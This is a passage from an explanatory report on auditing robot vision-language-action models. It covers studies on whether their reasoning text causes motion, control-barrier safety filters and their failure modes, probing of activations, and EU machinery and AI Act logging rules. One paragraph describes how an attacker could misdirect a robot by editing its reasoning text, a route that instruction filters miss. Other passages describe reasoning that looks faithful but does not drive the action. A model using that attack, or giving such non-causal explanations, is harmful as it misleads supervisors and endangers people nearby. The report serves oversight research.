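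But the text does not fully determine the motion. Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but success remained 38 points below it. In that condition, a supervisor would have read the right plan, yet the robot failed about four times in ten. In the second row, the supervisor would have read a plan for the wrong object, although the robot usually did the right task. These conflicts are artificial, since reasoning will normally agree with the instruction, but they show that a readable plan does not reliably predict the motion.

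The effect also depends on the task. In an earlier run on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, corrupting the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points in this group, where ten tasks share one scene and only language can identify the right one. Success fell by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other groups, where the scene shows more of what the task is.

The study covers one model in simulation. The researchers' insertion method also duplicated the markers around the text, which may have changed the size of the effects. They did not test an empty text, so part of the 47.8 points may come from removing bad reasoning rather than supplying good reasoning.

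Other robot models depend on their reasoning to different degrees. In TRAP, a study that Trinh and colleagues cite, researchers paired a model's reasoning with a mismatched instruction. One model, GraspVLA, did the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. Trinh and colleagues also cite the work that introduced embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a VLA to reason in text about a scene before acting. In that work, people corrected the robot's reasoning once per attempt, which raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

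An attacker can misdirect the robot by changing the same reasoning text that a supervisor uses to correct it. Someone who controls the software between the reasoning and the motion could change an object's name in that text without touching the camera or the instruction. Trinh and colleagues point out that common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to confirm a command, do not cover the reasoning text.

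### Reasoning that matches the motion without causing it

Tests on driving models suggest caution in judging a model's reasoning by how well it matches the action. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models. They changed the sentence stating the model's decision, for example from passing a truck on the right to passing it on the left, and kept the camera images the same. They measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the change caused by rewording the sentence without altering its meaning. For scale, they compared the result with the change from blanking the camera images.

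Changing the meaning of the text had the most effect on a model called Alpamayo-1.5, where it had 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is drastic, so even a fraction of its effect can be large. The same edit moved the end of the path by an average of about 2 metres more than rewording did, which matters for a car. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, hardly responded to the meaning. Changing it had an average of 3.3% of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters had 15.7%. They apparently needed some text but made little use of its content.

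Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car's path ended on the side given in its own unedited reasoning. On one dataset, AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, about what a coin toss would give. (Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they sound, because a car can move slightly left within its lane while the road curves right.)

AutoVLA's reasoning text therefore predicted the car's direction well, even though changing the text's meaning barely changed the path. The text and the path probably both came from the same processing of the scene. A supervisor could use such text to anticipate the car's movements but could not steer the car by editing it, and an investigator should not treat the text as the cause of a crash.

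Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. The scene, the reasoning and the action must be consistent if the text determines the action, but they can also be consistent when the network bypasses the text. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies and used its scores to train a driving VLA. This made the VLA 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in a scene as a leading model. However, training against a consistency checker could also teach a network to write more convincing text that still does not control the car.

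Any developer with access to a VLA's reasoning text can run the editing test. In the mug task, they could change "go round the laptop" to "go straight across" and leave the images unchanged. If the arm still takes the same detour, the reasoning text did not cause it.

### Pictures of the goal and planned paths

Just as with text, giving a robot a subgoal image does not prove that the robot uses it. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with each part of its prompt left out at random, so it can work with or without a subtask or a subgoal image. Removing the image is an easy way to test whether it matters. The microwave task described earlier gives some evidence that it does, since π0.7 needed subgoal images to do well there.

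A planned path would give a reviewer more to check. Google's planner Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can mark points on a camera image that form a path around obstacles. Software could compare those points with the outline of the laptop before the arm moves. However, the points do not include depth, and a VLA producing the motion may not follow them. Conventional software could follow them more strictly, but it would then produce much of the motion instead of the VLA.

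All of these steps take time. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which combines reasoning in words and pictures, lists the added delay as a limitation and lets the robot skip some of the reasoning, but this leaves gaps in what a supervisor can read. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that reasoning before acting can also lower the success of stronger VLAs, and tests moving the reasoning to a later point. Text that comes after the decision may slow the robot less, but nobody can use it to prevent a bad decision.

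Readable steps mainly restore some ability to see what a robot is about to do. They can also help an investigator notice that the robot had the wrong target. They are one more thing to log for replay. Trinh and colleagues got identical results when they repeated their simulated tests with the same settings, so a run can be repeatable even when the model generates text.

### A filter that corrects unsafe motions

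A safety filter can check a VLA's commands without an explanation from the model. It takes the VLA's next command, the robot's joint angles and an estimate of where the hazard is. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe command.

Many such filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the current state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive when the robot is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the laptop rule, it could be

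h(x) = distance from gripper to laptop − 15 cm

The filter allows a command only if

h'(x) + a·h(x) ≥ 0

Here h'(x) is how fast h would change if the robot carried out the command. It is negative when the gripper is approaching the laptop. The constant a is a positive number that engineers choose, and a larger value lets the gripper approach faster. For a laptop that stays still, the condition means that the gripper's speed towards it can never exceed a times the remaining margin. With a = 10 per second, the limits are:

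| Distance from laptop | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---:|---:|---|
| 25 cm | 10 cm | Approach at up to 100 cm per second |
| 17 cm | 2 cm | Approach at up to 20 cm per second |
| 15 cm | 0 cm | No further approach |
| 13 cm | −2 cm | Only retreat, at 20 cm per second or more |

If the gripper starts outside the zone and the condition always holds, the gripper can never enter. Even at the fastest permitted approach, the margin shrinks in proportion to its size, so it approaches zero without becoming negative.

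Suppose the gripper is 17 cm away and the VLA commands 50 cm per second towards the laptop and 10 cm per second sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the laptop to 20 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The gripper can therefore slide along the edge of the zone, whereas rejecting the whole chunk could leave it stuck.

### Tests of safety filters on π0.5

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS and tested it with π0.5. At the start of a task, a vision-language model picks the most dangerous obstacle based on the scene and the instruction. A detector finds that obstacle in the camera image, and software uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function measures the gap between the two, and the filter adjusts each command to keep them apart. The VLA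 does not need to be retrained.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the method, using five ellipsoids to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm. It tracks the hazard as it moves by following small patches of the camera image. Agarwal tested this version in simulation under six conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, and then on a small real arm. The table compares π0.5 with and without each filter.

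| Test | Result | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AEGIS, still hazards, simulation | Collisions | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| | Task success | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal's filter, mostly moving hazards, simulation | Collisions | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| | Task success | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal's filter, real arm | Arm touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| | Task success | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

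The large reduction in collisions held up when another researcher, Agarwal, reran AEGIS on still hazards with a different model picking the obstacle. The robot collided in 30.8% of episodes, almost exactly the original rate. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the hazard moved more than a millimetre from where it should have been. When only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the rate with mostly moving hazards fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

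The filters need very little computing time. AEGIS took about 0.4 milliseconds per command on a powerful graphics card. On a laptop, Agarwal's filter took no more than 2.2 milliseconds for 99% of commands, while π0.5 took about 177 milliseconds to produce a chunk of motion. Identifying and locating the hazard took about a second and a half, but this happened only once per task.

AEGIS raised the overall success rate, probably because knocking over an obstacle often makes the task fail, but on the longest tasks success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that a detour can take the arm to positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as higher above the table, where the VLA may behave erratically. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all commands, and π0.5 could not account for those corrections until it generated its next chunk of actions.

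*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a whole action chunk at once, because correcting each command separately is poorly suited to VLAs. Such a filter can account for a limit that the arm would reach only later in the chunk. In a demonstration on a real robot, the arm went around a fragile bottle and finished its task.

### Where a safety filter fails

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents the gripper from colliding with the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the system picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. In their tests, collisions still happened, mainly because the system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size.

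Moving a hazard by 5 cm, as someone could easily do by nudging a laptop while reaching for a pen, can also undo most of the protection. In one of Agarwal's tests, the filter kept guarding the hazard's original position after the hazard had moved. It kept 82% of its benefit when the shift was 2.5 cm, but only 28% when it was 5 cm.

Better vision would not prevent every collision. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest, Agarwal's filter collided in 22.4% of episodes using cameras and in 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and position. The filter predicts the arm's movement only approximately and checks it at intervals. It also does not guard the elbow or upper arm, so in the mug task the elbow could still swing into the laptop's screen.

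An auditor should also check what happens when the filter finds no acceptable command. Agarwal's version executes the VLA's original command and records that it did so. A robot outside a stationary laptop's zone can always satisfy the condition by stopping, so the hard cases are those in which part of the arm already seems to be inside the zone. Executing an unfiltered command is a poor choice near people, and Agarwal acknowledges that the system needs a safe fallback.

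A filter can enforce only rules that engineers can write in terms of measurable quantities, such as how fast a joint turns or how hard the gripper squeezes. A barrier function for "use the clean plate" would need another system to identify which plate is clean. Even for the laptop, a neural network may select the object the limit applies to. AEGIS guards only the obstacle it rates most dangerous, so it might protect the laptop and leave a glass of water beside it unprotected. A developer can specify the laptop in advance, but the vision system still has to find it.

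The filter restores the ability to check a VLA's motion against a rule. If it logs the VLA's original command, the corrected command and the laptop's estimated position, an investigator can also determine after an accident whether the vision system was wrong or the filter failed. The investigator cannot tell from the log why the VLA headed for the laptop.

### Looking inside the network

To explain that, researchers would have to study the VLA's activations, the numbers it computes between the camera image and the motion. They can record activations in many scenes and train a small network, called a probe, to turn them into a readable estimate of a particular fact, such as the position of the laptop.

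If the gripper hits the laptop, a probe could help determine whether the network failed to recognise the laptop or recognised it but did not avoid it. Ordinary logs don't record this. But a successful probe proves only that the information is present in the network. To find out whether the robot uses it, researchers have to steer the network by changing its activations and measure whether the motion changes, which is the same logic as editing the reasoning text.

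RageVLA's developers did something similar when they shuffled its list of object positions, but they had built that list into the model. In π0, researchers would first have to find where the network represents the laptop's position, if it does so in any usable form.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a safety filter that bases its limits partly on a VLA's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the others. The filter reuses information the VLA has already computed, but it therefore depends on the network it is supposed to restrain. If the attention is misleading in the same situations in which the VLA misbehaves, the filter may fail when it is most needed.

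Reading and steering activations is the least developed of these methods, and an auditor could not yet rely on it to approve a robot. It also requires access to the network, which Nvidia gives outsiders for GR00T N1 but Google generally does not for its VLAs. The method could become more important if companies stop using words to pass instructions from their planning networks to their motion networks. In Figure's Helix 02, for example, a probe might be one of the few ways to learn what instructions the planning network has sent.

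We can sometimes tell whether a model relies on its instruction by changing the instruction, without looking inside the network. Gao and colleagues gave a version of π0.5 an empty instruction in a familiar LIBERO scene, and it still picked up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket, so the words had little effect there.

### How the methods compare with generated code

These methods work best together. In the mug task, a filter could keep the gripper out of the zone while a supervisor could use the reasoning text to notice that the robot is reaching for the wrong mug. But the combination would not show a reviewer the whole planned path before the arm moves, as a generated program sometimes can.

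Generated code isn't fully checkable either. Gao and colleagues, who are promoting a code-based system, admit that ordinary robot programs use whatever their vision functions return without checking it, and that a mistake halfway through a long task may not show until the end. The last row of the table therefore describes a program with good logs, which is still an imperfect standard.

| Method | Read the behaviour before it runs | Check it against a rule | Replay it | Find the part at fault |
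|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Partly, for the next few seconds, if the motion follows the text | Weakly, because software can check the words but not the path | Possible if the log includes the text | Can reveal a wrong target, but the text may not be the cause |
| Subgoal images | Partly, because they show the goal but not the path | Weakly, at the goal only | Possible if the log includes the images | Can reveal a wrong goal, but the robot may have ignored it |
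| Safety filter | Only the limit itself | Yes, for measurable limits, if the hazard's position is right | Possible if the log includes the hazard's position and the corrections | Can separate a vision or filter error from a bad VLA command |
| Internal features | Not yet | Not yet | No improvement | Might show whether the network recognised an object and used that information |
| Generated code | Yes, except for what happens inside the primitives | Yes, sometimes for the whole path | Possible with the function versions and their recorded outputs | Often, by testing each function separately |

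## What safety rules require robot makers to document

Companies that sell robots in Europe will soon have to keep records about their robots' safety systems. These rules apply whether a generated program or a VLA controls the robot. They rarely require records of why a robot made a particular motion, so a company could comply even if nobody can explain the motion.

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers imports, so American and Chinese makers must comply when they sell in the EU. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, as well as many household appliances, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi. A home robot might count as one, in which case other product rules would apply instead.

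### Which learned systems need outside assessment

Robots as a category are not on the Regulation's list of higher-risk machines, so most makers can assess their own robots and declare them compliant. The list does include machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. An example is stopping the robot's arm when a hand is detected. For these systems, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

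In one of the permitted procedures, the notified body examines the technical documents and a sample of the machine, and carries out tests. Its certificate lasts at most five years. The body can release its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees, apart from its duties to the authorities, so a customer may see the certificate but not the evidence behind it.

The assessment covers only the learned safety system. If a VLA moves the arm, but a laser scanner with conventional software stops the arm when a person comes near, this rule does not require an outside assessment of the VLA.

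It is unclear whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if its weights are frozen after training. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because its behaviour evolved during training. However, the Regulation's introduction excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to perform certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn anything new, but nobody programmed its functions in the usual sense.

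Intertek's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule. The Regulation's stated reasons for outside assessment include opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network still has both properties. But Intertek is a certification company that stands to gain from a broad reading, and its reading is not official. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that in April an editorial group was still working on the European Commission's guide to the Regulation.

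### What makers must keep, and for how long

The Regulation has separate retention periods for software versions, safety decisions and technical documents.

| Record | Which machines | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold or first used, and data on interventions | All machines with control systems | 5 years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | 1 year after collection |
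| Technical documents, including the risk assessment and test results | All machines | 10 years after the machine is sold or first used |

Suppose a maker uploads new safety software on 1 April 2027 and the robot injures someone on 10 June that year. The maker must keep the record of the upload until April 2032, but after 10 June 2028 it could delete the data on the robot's safety decisions during the accident. An investigator who starts after that date might be able to identify the software but have no record of those decisions.

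The logs in the first two rows exist only so that compliance can be checked by a national authority, which must give reasons when it requests them. The Regulation does not give the injured person, the robot's owner or an independent researcher a right to see them. This is a narrow form of auditability, but it still counts as one because the authority is independent of the developer.

An authority can also request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it needs this to check compliance. It could find a wrong distance or a missing check in the code of a conventional safety filter, but it would learn little from the code that runs a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Makers of autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensors must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limits, its data and how they tested it. For a learned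 system, this description would probably be more informative than the code.

The five-year log covers only safety software, so a company could replace a VLA every week and log only the versions of the safety filter below it. A separate rule requires a machine to collect evidence when someone modifies software installed on it, but has no retention period of its own. That rule might not apply to a VLA that runs on the company's own servers.

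### The mug task under these rules

If someone is typing on the laptop while the robot puts the mug on the plate, the 15 cm zone protects a hand as well as a screen. This matters legally because the Regulation's safety requirements define risk in terms of injury or damage to health. A rule that protects only the laptop may not be a safety function, although the Regulation also aims to protect property "where appropriate".

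The maker could put the protection in a fixed layer below whatever chooses the motion. A sensor would measure the distance to the hand, and conventional software would limit the arm's speed. A notified body would not have to assess this layer as a learned system. If another company sold the layer as a separate safety component, though, it might need outside assessment unless its maker fully applied recognised standards. If the layer used a neural network to find the hand, the network would probably need outside assessment even if the VLA did not.

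A log from the fixed layer might include the distance to the hand, the speed the VLA commanded and the lower speed the filter allowed. This could well satisfy the duty to record the safety system's decisions, but it doesn't show why the VLA moved towards the hand.

With code as policy, the generated program could help an investigator explain the robot's motion, but the recording rules would not clearly require the maker to keep it, because the safety function is in the layer below. The program's readability therefore helps only if the maker chooses to store the program, or if a contract or another law requires it.

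The maker could instead rely on whatever chooses the motion to keep the gripper away from the hand:

- **Generated program:** The program would now be safety software, and each new program would arguably be a new version that belongs in the five-year log. The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes itself. A language model that chooses a new safety margin for every task could easily break this rule.
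- **VLA:** If frozen networks count as self-evolving, a notified body would have to assess the VLA's safety function, and the maker would have to record data on its safety decisions. The text does not require the data to explain a decision, so a log that only makes a replay possible would probably be enough.

Most makers will probably prefer the fixed layer, because testing a speed limit is much easier than showing that a VLA almost never touches a hand. A layer that works independently of the VLA is also safer. But the law then mainly pushes makers to document the fixed layer, which was already the easiest part of the robot to check.

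General-purpose robots could have more trouble with the requirement that a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A filter can keep the robot within its movement space, but it can't check whether picking up a mug is part of the robot's task. The maker of a robot that accepts almost any instruction might define its task so broadly that the rule excludes very little.

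### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the Machinery Regulation's records, these logs can help someone trace what a system did without explaining why.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and changed how they apply to machinery. For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time.

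The AI Act originally put machinery in a group of products to which both the Act and the machinery rules would have applied in full. The Omnibus moved it to a group to which only a few provisions of the Act apply directly. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP (2026), a French occupational safety organisation, says the change reorganises duties and that its effects depend on what the Commission writes.

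The new requirements could make robots easier to audit. They must reflect the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, including Article 13, which requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. If the Commission applies this strictly to robots, makers may have to provide more than a list of joint angles.

However, a VLA may not count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation or convenience do not qualify, and being part of a regulated product is not enough. A VLA sold to move mugs would probably not qualify, but a network sold to stop the arm near people would. Protecting the laptop could also count as a safety function, because the definition includes property.

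### What standards add

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set broad goals and leave much of the detail to technical standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but if a product follows one that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to recognise standards under the new Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group.

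The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the installation around it, including its safeguards. Standards like this deal mainly with protective functions, such as stopping the arm or limiting its speed. A robot can perform these functions without producing a readable reason for each motion.

Cutting the power makes many robot arms safe, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Figure's Helix 02, which uses a neural network to balance, may therefore need a safe way of stopping more urgently than a readable plan.

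### Proposals to require readable decisions

The Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring readable decisions. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". This rule could apply to the VLA itself, not just to the safety layer.

The explanation rule is weaker than it first appears. It is one of the Regulation's ergonomic principles, which aim to reduce the operator's stress and fatigue, and it applies only "where relevant", which is open to interpretation. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, a maker only has to come as close as possible. The rule also doesn't require the explanation to give the real cause of the motion.

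Generated code would not automatically comply either, because most operators can't read Python. But a program could display a plain description of each step, and a reviewer could compare that description with the function the step calls. For a VLA, a standard could require makers to edit the reasoning text and measure whether the motion changes, as Trinh and colleagues did. A plausible sentence alone would then be much less likely to satisfy a requirement to explain why the robot acted.

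Researchers have also proposed more specific requirements. The draft IEEE P7001 standard has separate scales, so a buyer or regulator could demand records of internal decisions without also asking for source code. But a maker has little reason to meet a high level on any scale unless someone demands it.

Recent industry lobbying has focused on delaying the rules. The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), from several industry associations, warns that companies and authorities may interpret the new provisions differently. The associations want outside assessment of learned safety systems to start at least 24 months after the Commission's guide settles how to interpret the provisions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes any postponement.

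CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) also asks to delay the rules on software tampering and the five-year version log. It argues that the requirements are unclear and that the relevant standards will not arrive until late 2026, leaving small manufacturers little time. The complaints are reasonable, since a company can't easily design a log without knowing what an authority will accept. The Omnibus changed the Machinery Regulation but included neither postponement.

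The Commission could also add VLAs themselves to the list of systems that need outside assessment, whether or not they perform a safety function. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Regulation, a new category must present a serious inherent risk, and the evidence includes at least four years of accident data. Few VLAs have been in commercial use for that long. Even after four years, the required records may show that the safety layer failed to stop a motion without showing that the VLA caused it.
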